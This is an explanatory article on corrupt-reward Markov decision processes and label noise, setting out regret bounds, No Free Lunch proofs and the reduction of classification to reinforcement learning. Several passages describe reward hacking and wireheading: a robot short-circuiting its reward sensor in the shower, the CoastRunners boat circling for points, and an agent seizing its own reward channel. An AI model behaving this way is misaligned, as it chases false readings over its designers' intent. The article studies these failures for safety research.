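# Corrupted rewards and noisy labels: corrupt-reward Markov decision processes and how supervised learning relates to reinforcement learning

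## What are supervised learning, reinforcement learning and corrupted feedback?

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to make a computer program improve from data instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the program receives examples with the answers attached, such as photographs with the name of the animal in each. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for what it did. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, distinguish the two by what people can provide. People read handwriting easily but cannot explain how, so they provide examples. Hardly anyone can run a national power grid efficiently, but people can tell how well an attempt went, so they provide scores.

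In both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, a program learns from feedback that may be wrong. In supervised learning, an annotator may label a picture of a dog "cat", an error usually called label noise. In reinforcement learning, a sensor may report that a dirty floor is clean, and the resulting error in the reward is usually called reward corruption. In both cases, the learner receives the observed label or reward, but its success depends on the true one.

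### Learning from labelled examples

Inputs $x$, such as photographs, come from a fixed probability distribution $D(x)$ that the learner does not control. Each input has a label $y$. The learner chooses a hypothesis $h$, a rule that predicts a label $h(x)$ for any input. A loss function $L(y, h(x))$ measures how wrong each prediction is. For categorical labels, the standard loss is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an incorrect one. For quantities, such as the profit from a credit-card customer, the loss is usually the squared difference between $y$ and $h(x)$.

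A good hypothesis has a low expected loss:

$$\sum_x D(x)\, L(y, h(x)).$$

Common inputs weigh more in this sum than rare ones. Under the 0/1 loss, misclassifying every photograph of a breed adds 0.01 to the sum if the breed makes up 1% of the photographs and 0.5 if it makes up half of them. The learner cannot compute the sum because it does not know $D$, so it computes each hypothesis's average loss on the training examples and picks the hypothesis with the lowest average. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, and it works well given enough data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard guarantee that, with $T$ examples and a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate hypotheses, the expected loss of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one on average by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/T}$.

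That guarantee applies to the labels the learner receives. The person or machine that supplies them is called an oracle, and its labels can be wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines, failing sensors and deliberate manipulation among the causes. It also distinguishes the risk of a hypothesis, which is its error rate against the true labels, from its disagreement rate, which is its error rate against the oracle's labels. The two are equal only when the oracle's labels are correct.

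Suppose one photograph in ten shows a small fluffy dog, and the annotator labels all of these dogs as cats. A perfect classifier then has a risk of zero and a disagreement rate of 10%. For a classifier that copies the annotator's mistake, the two figures are swapped. Empirical risk minimisation favours the bad classifier, and more photographs from the same annotator make it more likely to be chosen. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) still defines the goal as a low loss on the clean distribution, even though every training example comes from the corrupted one.

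### Acting for reward

Barto and Dietterich's example of reinforcement learning is a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a signal. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to go. The person chooses where to stand, so no fixed distribution $D$ determines where the next reading comes from.

When actions also have lasting consequences, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ determine the next state $s'$, and a reward function assigns the step a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.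 The agent aims to find a policy with a high expected total reward. Many versions give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor below 1.

Rewards can depend on both state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes them depend on the state alone, written $R(s)$. This loses little, since a larger set of states can represent the other cases. A two-state version of the paper's house robot example is enough to illustrate the setup. The robot is either in the kitchen, where it does useful work worth 0.8 per step, or in the shower, where it achieves almost nothing, worth 0.1. It can stay or change rooms.

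Suppose that, under some policy, the robot leaves the kitchen with probability 0.1 at each step and leaves the shower with probability 0.3. In the long run it must enter the shower as often as it leaves it. If $d$ is the share of time it spends in the kitchen, then $0.1\,d = 0.3\,(1-d)$, so $d = 0.75$, and the robot spends the other quarter of its time in the shower. The technical term for these shares is occupancy measure. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) defines it as the long-run frequency of each pair of state and action under a policy, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that gives the distant future less weight.

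With the shares in hand, the average reward per step is a weighted sum over states:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s) = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.625.$$

This has the same form as the expected loss of a classifier, except that the weights $d_\pi(s)$ depend on the policy $\pi$, whereas the weights $D(x)$ do not depend on the classifier. If a robot learns to favour the shower, it will spend more of its time there, so the shower states will get more weight.

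Regret measures how far a policy falls short. Everitt and colleagues define it as how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy for that environment, a policy that knows from the start how the environment works. Here the best policy stays in the kitchen and collects 80 in a hundred steps. The wandering policy collects about 62.5, so its regret is 17.5. A robot that never leaves the shower collects 10 and has a regret of 70. (All three figures ignore the first few steps, in which a robot may have to change rooms.)

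Regret is more useful to the analyst than to the agent. Barto and Dietterich point out that a learner could compute its regret only if it already knew the best choice, in which case it wouldn't need to compute it. The close counterpart in supervised learning is the expected loss of the chosen hypothesis minus that of the best one available, which Foster and Rakhlin also call regret.

### How much the feedback reveals

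Labels and rewards give the learner different amounts of information, even when both are correct. For example, a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes might be shown a fox and answer "cat".

With full-information feedback, the program then sees the label "fox" and can work out the loss for every answer, which is 0 for "fox" and 1 for "cat" or "dog". With bandit feedback, it learns only that "cat" was wrong. The animal may be a dog or a fox, and the program must wait for a similar picture to find out more. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where a player sees only the payout of the lever just pulled. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a realistic case in which a program guesses among more than 10,000 possible labels for an image and a human rater says only whether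 the guess is correct.

A program that is told only whether its guess was correct can still obtain true labels by guessing at random and keeping only the pictures it got right. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) uses this filtering step to turn bandit feedback into full labels. The more possible labels there are, the more pictures this method needs. With three labels, about one picture in three is kept, so 300 pictures yield about 100 labelled ones. With 10,000 labels, it would take about a million pictures to get the same 100.

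Cleverer methods do better, though not always by much. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that bandit feedback can multiply the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of the number of labels. Erez and colleagues find that the effect on regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ labels depends on the number of candidate hypotheses. If that number is small compared with $\sqrt{KT}$, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, about as it would with full labels. If it is large, regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, which is 100 times $\sqrt{T}$ when there are 10,000 labels.

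Bandit feedback also changes which methods work. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first try of option 2 gives nothing. The learner then chooses option 1 in every later round and gets 1/4 less reward per round, on average, than option 2 would give. If the learner saw the rewards of both options in every round, it would soon switch to option 2 under the same greedy rule. A learner with bandit feedback therefore has to explore, which means trying options that currently look worse.

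The learner can't influence the states in either of these examples. For example, the next photograph doesn't depend on the last answer. Murphy calls this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The learner sees a situation and receives a reward for the action it chooses, but the action doesn't affect later situations. A contextual bandit lies halfway between supervised learning and a full MDP.

### From true signal to observed signal

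The feedback described so far may have been limited, but it was correct. Errors can be described as the effect of a channel between the world and the learner, which takes in a true signal and outputs an observed signal that may differ from it. For the photograph, the true signal may be the animal in it, and the observed signal is the label on file. For the robot, the true signal may be the value of its work, and the observed signal is the reading of the reward sensor.

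*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) represents the channel as a table that gives the probability of each observed signal for each true signal. With some tables, the proportions of the true signals can be calculated from those of the observed signals. Suppose an annotator labels 20% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats. If a share $p$ of the animals are cats, the share of "cat" labels will be $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7p$. Someone who knows both error rates and finds 45% "cat" labels can calculate that $p$ is one half, without knowing which labels are wrong. If the annotator instead tosses a coin for every picture, half the labels will be "cat" whatever the value of $p$, so $p$ can't be calculated from the labels.

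In Everitt and colleagues' version of the house robot, standing in the shower short-circuits the reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. The kitchen still yields an observed reward of 0.8. After a hundred steps in the shower, the robot has an observed reward of 100 but a true reward of 10. The formal model for such cases, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), is an MDP that has an observed reward as well as a true one.

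What a learner can do about errors depends on how they arise, and three kinds need separate treatment.

**Random noise** consists of errors that occur afresh each time with fixed probabilities. For example, if a bathroom scale's display flickers by a few hundred grams around the right weight, averaging fifty readings removes most of the error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that supply rewards to language models, defines an error as random if, once the true reward is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the answer. A checker may still accept a wrong answer, but rephrasing the answer does not make this more likely. Random errors need not cancel out, as the annotator with the 20% and 10% error rates shows, but they shift the averages in a regular way.

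**Systematic error** recurs whenever the same state, input or kind of answer comes up. A thermometer that hangs in the afternoon sun reads too high every sunny afternoon, so the average of a thousand such readings is also too high. The fluffy dogs and the shower are examples of systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) uses the term for a checker that consistently gives the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Gupta and Joshi add that systematic errors are learnable: with training, a policy may come to exploit them or steer clear of them, whereas random errors offer no pattern to learn. This is the most important consequence for reinforcement learning.

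**An adversary with a limited budget** chooses its errors to do harm but cannot make many of them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a restaurant recommender facing fake reviews from competitors. In their model, the environment first produces a genuine reward for every option. The adversary may then alter these rewards, knowing the history and the learner's current probabilities but not which option the learner will pick. The largest alteration to any option in each round, summed over all rounds, may not exceed a budget $C$. If rewards range from 0 to 1, changing a review from 1 to 0 in each of ten rounds uses up 10. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) uses a simpler budget, the number of rounds the adversary may corrupt.

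Lykouris and colleagues compute regret from the altered rewards, while Everitt and colleagues compute it from the true ones. The difference hardly matters under a budget, because neither the learner's total nor that of the best fixed option can shift by more than $C$, so the two regrets differ by at most $2C$. Without a budget, they can differ completely. For example, the robot in the shower has no regret when measured by the observed reward, but the worst possible regret when measured by the true reward.

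When can a learner recover the true signal, or at least do nearly as well as if it had? And do the answers researchers have found for labels also hold for rewards? They might, because any supervised task can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning task in which a smaller loss means a larger reward. But a learner can use a label to score every possible answer, on inputs it did not choose, whereas a reward scores only the action taken, in a state that the learner's own policy helped bring about.

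## What is a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, and can any agent learn in one?

A corrupt-reward Markov decision process (CRMDP) is an MDP with an added rule that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent sees. Everitt and colleagues introduced it to cover faulty sensors, badly chosen scores and tampering in a single model. Their two main negative results are that no agent can do well in every environment if the corruption can take any form, and that two natural kinds of agent can end up with the least possible reward even in an easy environment with only two corrupt states.

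### The model

Everitt and colleagues mark true quantities with a dot and observed ones with a hat. They start with an MDP that has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is $\dot{R}(s)$. They then add a corruption function $C$, which maps a state and a true reward to an observed reward.

The observed reward in state $s$ is therefore

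$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

In most states, $C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged. A state is corrupt if $\hat{R}(s)$ and $\dot{R}(s)$ differ. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent definition that takes $\hat{R}$ as the extra component and leaves $C$ implicit.

The corruption function is deterministic, so all its errors are systematic. Systematic errors are harder to handle than the random noise in rewards that most reinforcement learning methods allow for.

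The agent sees its states, its actions and the observed rewards, but never the true rewards. It knows only that its environment $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$ of CRMDPs. For example, if the robot has a floor plan of the house but doesn't know which room has the faulty sensor, the class has one member for each possible room. A policy $\pi$ here can use the whole observed history to choose the next action, so it includes any learning the agent does.

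Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps in environment $\mu$. In this notation, the regret and the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret anywhere in the class, are

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t).$$

This is a harsh standard. An agent that does perfectly in 99 environments and terribly in one gets no credit for the 99.

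### A shower, a boat and a hijacked channel

For the house robot, $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged in the kitchen, so a true 0.8 appears as 0.8. In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

The boat race is a real case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which players are meant to finish a course quickly but earn points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

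In the CRMDP version, the true reward might depend on the boat's final position or its finishing time, whichever the designers cared about. The corruption function raises the observed reward in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged on most of the course. The score counted targets exactly as its programmers intended, but the reward is still corrupt because it differs from what the designers wanted. The term covers a badly chosen score as well as a broken sensor.

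The model can represent wireheading, in which an agent hijacks its own reward channel, if each state also records whether the agent controls that channel. $C_s$ then returns 1 in every state where the agent has control. The agent's actions can take it into those states but can't change $C$ itself, so corruption that shifts with the agent's behaviour needs an extended model. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and they leave open what happens when that information is corrupt.

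### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi', t).$$

The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. Even the best possible policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large.

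The proof gives every environment a mirror environment, in which good states are bad and bad states are good but all the readings are the same. For the house robot, the mirror environment has a true reward of 0.2 in the kitchen and 0.9 in the shower. The kitchen sensor now turns 0.2 into 0.8, and the shower sensor still returns 1. A robot in either house reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These are the results over a hundred steps, again ignoring the first few:

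| Policy | True reward, original house | True reward, mirror house | Regret, original house | Regret, mirror house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 80 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Stays in the shower | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Wanders, 75% of the time in the kitchen | 62.5 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 |

In every row, the two true rewards add up to 100 and the two regrets add up to 70, so no policy can have a regret below 35 in both houses. The general proof uses the same approach.

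1. **Build the mirror environment.** For any $\mu$, let $\mu^-$ have the same transition probabilities, the true reward $\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ is also a possible reward. Because the class contains all reward and corruption functions, it contains $\mu^-$.

2. **Check the readings.** In $\mu^-$ the observed reward is $C^-_s(1 - \dot{R}(s)) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$, which is the observed reward in $\mu$.

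3. **Compare the behaviour.** A policy chooses actions from observations alone. Since the observations and the transitions match, any given sequence of states and actions is equally likely in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$.

4. **Add the true rewards.** A step that earns $r$ in $\mu$ earns $1 - r$ in $\mu^-$, so over $t$ steps $G_t(\mu, \pi) + G_t(\mu^-, \pi) = t$.

5. **Find the best total in the mirror environment.** Let $G^{\max}$ and $G^{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals any policy can get in $\mu$. By step 4, the policy with the lowest total in $\mu$ has the highest in $\mu^-$, and that highest total is $t - G^{\min}$.

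6. **Add the regrets.** The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ plus its regret in $\mu^-$ is
$$\big[G^{\max} - G_t(\mu,\pi)\big] + \big[(t - G^{\min}) - (t - G_t(\mu,\pi))\big] = G^{\max} - G^{\min}.$$
The policy has dropped out of the sum. One of the two regrets must be at least half of $G^{\max} - G^{\min}$.

7. **Choose the environment.** $G^{\max} - G^{\min}$ is the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$. Taking the $\mu$ for which it is largest gives the theorem.

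The proof holds however long the agent runs and however clever it is. A robot that distrusts the reward it observes in the shower and bakes cakes instead is no better off, because the reward it observes for baking may be the false one.

The name comes from similar, older results in supervised learning, the No Free Lunch theorems, which concern inputs that the learner has not yet seen. With three unseen inputs and two possible labels, the labels could turn out eight ways. As *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains, every algorithm gets everything right in one of the eight cases and everything wrong in another. Its error is 1/3 in three cases and 2/3 in the remaining three, so the average is exactly 1/2. A supervised learner has fewer labels left to guess as it receives labels for more of the inputs, but an agent in a CRMDP may have visited every state many times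 and still not know which ones are good.

The theorem covers agents that assume nothing about the corruption. It may well be sensible for an agent to dismiss the mirror house by assuming that its sensors mostly work and preferring the simpler explanation, but a preference for simplicity may not be enough. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues a goal competently and one who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't separate the true one from others that lead to high regret. Their setting differs from a CRMDP, but both problems require something besides the observations to identify the right explanation.

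### More states make the bound worse

A bound of "at least half of the worst" still allows for a mediocre agent. In a house with many rooms, a counting argument raises that bound most of the way to the worst.

Suppose there are $n$ states, and the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step. Suppose also that every sensor is stuck at 0, which is possible because the class contains every corruption function. Now consider $n$ environments, where in environment $j$, state $j$ has a true reward of 1 and all the others have 0.

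The readings are 0 everywhere in all $n$ environments, so a given policy behaves in the same way in each of them. Let $d_i$ be the expected share of the $t$ steps that it spends in state $i$. These $n$ shares add up to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/n$. In the environment where that neglected state is the good one, the policy earns at most $t/n$. A policy that knew the environment would reach the good state in one move and earn at least $t - 1$. Dividing the difference by $t$ gives

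$$\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{t}.$$

Over a long run the last term vanishes, and the average regret is at least $1 - 1/n$. This bound is 1/2 with two states, the same as the No Free Lunch bound, and 0.96 with 25 states. The argument assumes stuck sensors only for simplicity, and it works for any fixed set of readings.

An agent that ignores the readings and moves to a random state at every step matches this bound. In the long run, it spends $1/n$ of its time in the best state, so it collects at least $1/n$ of the best possible reward and its average regret is at most $1 - 1/n$. Everitt and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no agent can outperform a random one. The theorem, with its factor of two, does not quite prove this, but the claim is true of worst-case regret when the agent can move freely between states.

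### The same argument for labels

A classifier faces the same difficulty if its oracle may be wrong in any way. Suppose a set of photographs is labelled "cat" or "dog", and that every label is correct in one possible world, while in another the true classes are swapped and every label is wrong. The learner receives the same photographs and labels in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier. If that classifier has an error rate of $r$ in the first world, it has $1 - r$ in the second, and the larger of the two is at least 1/2. Tossing a coin for every picture achieves exactly 1/2.

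The counting argument for rewards also applies to labels, with the number of possible labels, $K$, in place of the number of states. We can arrange the labels in a circle and consider $K$ worlds, numbered 0 to $K-1$, where the true label in world $i$ is $i$ places further round than the observed one. Any label the classifier gives a picture is correct in exactly one world. The classifier's accuracies across the $K$ worlds therefore add up to 1, so its error rate is at least $1 - 1/K$ in at least one of them.

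So the No Free Lunch result isn't peculiar to reinforcement learning. Researchers make progress on noisy labels because they start from assumptions that exclude the mirror world. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) point out that without such an assumption, the same labels also fit a world in which the two classes are swapped. For example, if 10% of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs and 20% of those labelled "dog" are cats, the figures in the swapped world are 90% and 80%. Blanchard and colleagues require the two error shares to add up to less than 1, which allows the first reading (0.3) and excludes its mirror image (1.7). The models of random noise in Diochnos's survey keep the error rate below 1/2 for every input, which rules out the mirror world in the same way.

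Even with the mirror world excluded, two different worlds can still look alike. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* lets the error rates vary between inputs and assumes only that the rates for the two labels add up to less than 1 for each input, so some signal remains for every input. But Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that this signal can still be useless.

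The construction has two easy kinds of input and a third kind, which we can think of as blurry pictures. In one world, two thirds of the blurry pictures are cats, and the annotator labels a quarter of those cats as dogs. In the other world, two thirds are dogs, and the annotator labels a quarter of those dogs as cats. In both worlds, exactly half of the blurry pictures are labeled "cat", since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best guess for a blurry picture is "cat" in one world and "dog" in the other, and the learner can't tell which world it is in, however many labels it sees.

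Im and Grigas bound the excess error when the sum of the two error rates is at most $\rho$. However much data a learner has, its worst-case error rate exceeds that of the best classifier by at least $\rho/16$. The error rate of plain empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best available hypothesis by at most $3\rho$, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The unavoidable excess error in this setting is therefore proportional to the amount of noise, which is far milder than the coin-toss result.

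Diochnos calls the general technique the method of induced distributions and illustrates it with a classic proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in which an adversary may replace a small share $\eta$ of the examples, both inputs and labels. Two candidate rules agree on one input and disagree on another, which occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. The adversary replaces each example it controls with the disputed input and the wrong label. If $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the disputed input appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true, so no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$. For example, the adversary needs to control only one example in eleven to prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below 10%.

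The technique also works when the corruption of rewards is limited. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) applies it to an MDP with one state and one action, in which an adversary supplies the reward with probability $\varepsilon$. Two such MDPs can have identical observed rewards while their true values differ by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

### Safe states, few corrupt states and easy environments

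Getting past the No Free Lunch theorem requires an assumption about how the observed reward relates to the true one. Under Everitt and colleagues' main assumption, limited reward corruption, some states are safe, meaning that the designers have made sure they are not corrupt. An example is any state in which the robot is back in the laboratory. All other states are risky, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt.

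The assumption can range from excluding nothing, when there are no safe states and $q$ equals the total number of states, to excluding all corruption, when $q = 0$. In the two-room house, $q = 1$ is enough to rule out the mirror environment, in which both sensors are wrong.

The number $q$ limits how many readings are wrong but not how wrong they are. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small $\varepsilon$, because all of their examples violate it. The shower shows 1 when the true reward is 0.1, and the lagoon gives a record score to a boat that is losing the race. An agent in search of high readings is likely to find the states where the error is large. If errors were always small, the problem would be close to solved. An agent could maximise the observed reward, and its regret would be at most $2\varepsilon$ per step,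 because it could overrate its own policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$.

For their next result they also want an environment in which nothing except the corruption causes trouble. An easy environment meets three conditions:

- From any state, the agent can reach any other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state, some action lets the agent stay there for certain.
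- For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$.

The third condition requires high rewards to be common among the risky states. If there are ten risky states, ordered from lowest to highest true reward, the first must have a true reward of at least 0.1, the second at least 0.2, and so on up to the last, which must have a true reward of 1. Without this condition, an environment might have a single good state whose observed reward is 0 because it is corrupt, among many others whose observed reward is 0 because they are worthless, and no agent could reasonably be expected to find it. The condition does not apply to the safe states, because plentiful reward there would make the task too easy.

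Everitt and colleagues admit that outside bandit problems and toy examples, an agent usually can't stay in whatever state it chooses. They add the conditions because a failure in an easy environment is stronger evidence of a real difficulty than a failure in a hard one.

### Two agents that fail in easy environments

Everitt and colleagues then test two idealised agents. Both start with a prior $b$, which gives positive probability to every environment in the class, and update it as they observe.

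The RL agent maximises the expected total of observed reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, converges to this agent's behaviour in simple settings. The CR agent ("CR" for "corrupt reward") maximises the expected total of true reward:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{CR}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} b(\mu)\, G_t(\mu, \pi).$$

The CR agent treats a reward reading only as evidence of the true reward. If it concludes that the shower's reading of 1 probably comes from a short circuit, it has no reason to stand in the shower. This seems like the right way to build an agent, and we would expect it to do much better.

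It does not, at least in the worst case. According to Theorem 16 of the paper, whenever $q$ is at least 2 there are classes with limited corruption and easy environments in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{risky}}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. (The shorter conference version prints the number of all states instead, but the proof gives the number of risky ones.) In an easy environment no risky state has a true reward below $1/|\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{risky}}|$, so this is as bad as a regret can get there.

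The proof needs two environments that look the same. For example, the robot could be in a house with five risky rooms, where it can go from any room to any other or stay put.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both environments | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in environment A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in environment B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

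Environment A has no corrupt states. Environment B has two, rooms 1 and 5, whose true rewards are swapped. Both environments are easy because the true rewards in each, from lowest to highest, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The construction needs a second corrupt state because lowering only room 5's true reward would leave two rooms at 0.2, and an easy environment allows only one.

The RL agent tours the house, finds the highest reading in room 5 and stays there. This is optimal in environment A. In environment B, it gets a reward of 0.2 per step while room 1 gives 1, so its regret is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ per step. A robot that picked a room at random and stayed there would average 0.6 per step in either environment. With a thousand risky rooms instead of five, the same exchange between two of them would give the RL agent a regret of 0.999 per step.

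Everitt and colleagues showed the same failure in a small experiment. An agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran Q-learning 100 times for a million steps each, with a random action one time in ten. Its average observed reward was 0.923, and its average true reward was 0.0085. An agent that spread its time evenly over the tiles would have earned about 0.13. With four goal tiles instead of one, Q-learning's true reward was still only 0.0092. This grid is not an easy environment in the technical sense, since nearly all its tiles have low rewards, but the agent did badly because it found the corrupt tile and stayed there, not because reward was scarce.

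It is harder to construct an environment in which the CR agent fails, because it needn't prefer the highest reading. Suppose its prior leads it to doubt readings of 1, so that after touring the house it settles in room 4. It then fails in an environment where room 4 has a true reward of 0.2, room 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other three readings are correct. Again two states are corrupt, the environment is easy, and the agent loses 0.8 per step. If its prior instead leads it to prefer room 1, which has the lowest reading, it fails in environment A, where no readings are corrupt.

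Whichever room the agent prefers, some environment with the same sensor readings has the lowest true reward in that room and a reward of 1 in another. The agent can't rule out that environment by staying longer, because each room's sensor is the only source of information about that room, so the agent has all the evidence it will ever get once it has seen all five. Decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one room while in another, removes this obstacle under some conditions.

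The argument requires the agent to favour one state, so Everitt and colleagues impose a condition on the prior. In at least one environment, after the agent has visited every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Nearly all priors satisfy this, in the technical sense that those that fail it have measure zero. The exceptions are highly uniform priors that leave several states tied for first place. An agent with such a tie might choose at random between the tied states, and then it would not end up in the same bad state every time. Quantilisation deliberately uses this kind of randomness by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one that scores highest.

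How much this should worry a designer depends on where corruption tends to occur. By definition, no policy beats the CR agent on average over environments drawn from its own prior. Theorem 16 concerns the agent's worst environment, which may be very unlikely under that prior. If two states in a thousand were corrupt at random, the agent's preferred state would be one of them only once in 500 times. But in the lagoon and shower examples, the agent went to the corrupt state because of its false reading. An agent that relies on readings will keep running that risk unless its prior happens to assign enough probability to such readings being false.

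## In what sense is supervised learning a special case of reinforcement learning?

Treating each prediction as an action and rewarding the correct ones turns a supervised learning task into a reinforcement learning task. This lets us compare wrong labels and false rewards directly in a single model. But the conversion loses information, and no equally general conversion exists in the other direction.

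### From labels to rewards

Mancuso and colleagues informally describe supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning to motivate their work on corrupt rewards. The policy is the classifier, and an action is the choice of a label for an input. The reward is 1 if the chosen label matches the true one and 0 otherwise. An oracle supplies these rewards for a fixed training set. If the oracle can make mistakes, the learner faces the same problem as an agent in a CRMDP.

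To make this exact, we need to choose the states, because a CRMDP attaches rewards to states rather than actions. Suppose the training set has $N$ photographs and there are $K$ possible labels. Each photograph $i$ has an input state, in which the agent sees the photograph and picks a label $a$. The agent then moves to an outcome state $(i, a)$, where it receives its reward. The environment then draws the next photograph at random, regardless of which label the agent picked.

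Let $y_i$ be the true label of photograph $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ the label on file. If $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the rewards in the outcome states are

$$\dot{R}(i,a) = \mathbb{1}[a = y_i], \qquad \hat{R}(i,a) = \mathbb{1}[a = \tilde{y}_i].$$

The input states have a reward of 0, both true and observed. For a photograph of a fox that the annotator has labelled "dog", the outcome states look like this:

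| Agent's answer | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| "fox" | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0 |

One wrong label corrupts exactly two outcome states, however many labels are possible. The observed reward is too low for answering with the true label and too high for answering with the recorded one. Every other answer matches neither label, so its observed reward is correct. With 1,000 photographs, ten possible labels and 50 labelling mistakes, 100 of the 10,000 outcome states are corrupt.

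Corrupt states need not come in pairs in other CRMDPs. An oracle that grades each answer separately could accept both "fox" and "dog" for the same photograph, which would corrupt only one state. Label noise is therefore a restricted kind of reward corruption, in which exactly one answer per input appears right.

The translation also turns random errors into systematic ones. An annotator may mislabel photographs at random, but each wrong label then stays in the training set. The agent gets the same false reward every time it gives that answer to that photograph, so the error can average out only across similar photographs, not over repeated passes through the training set.

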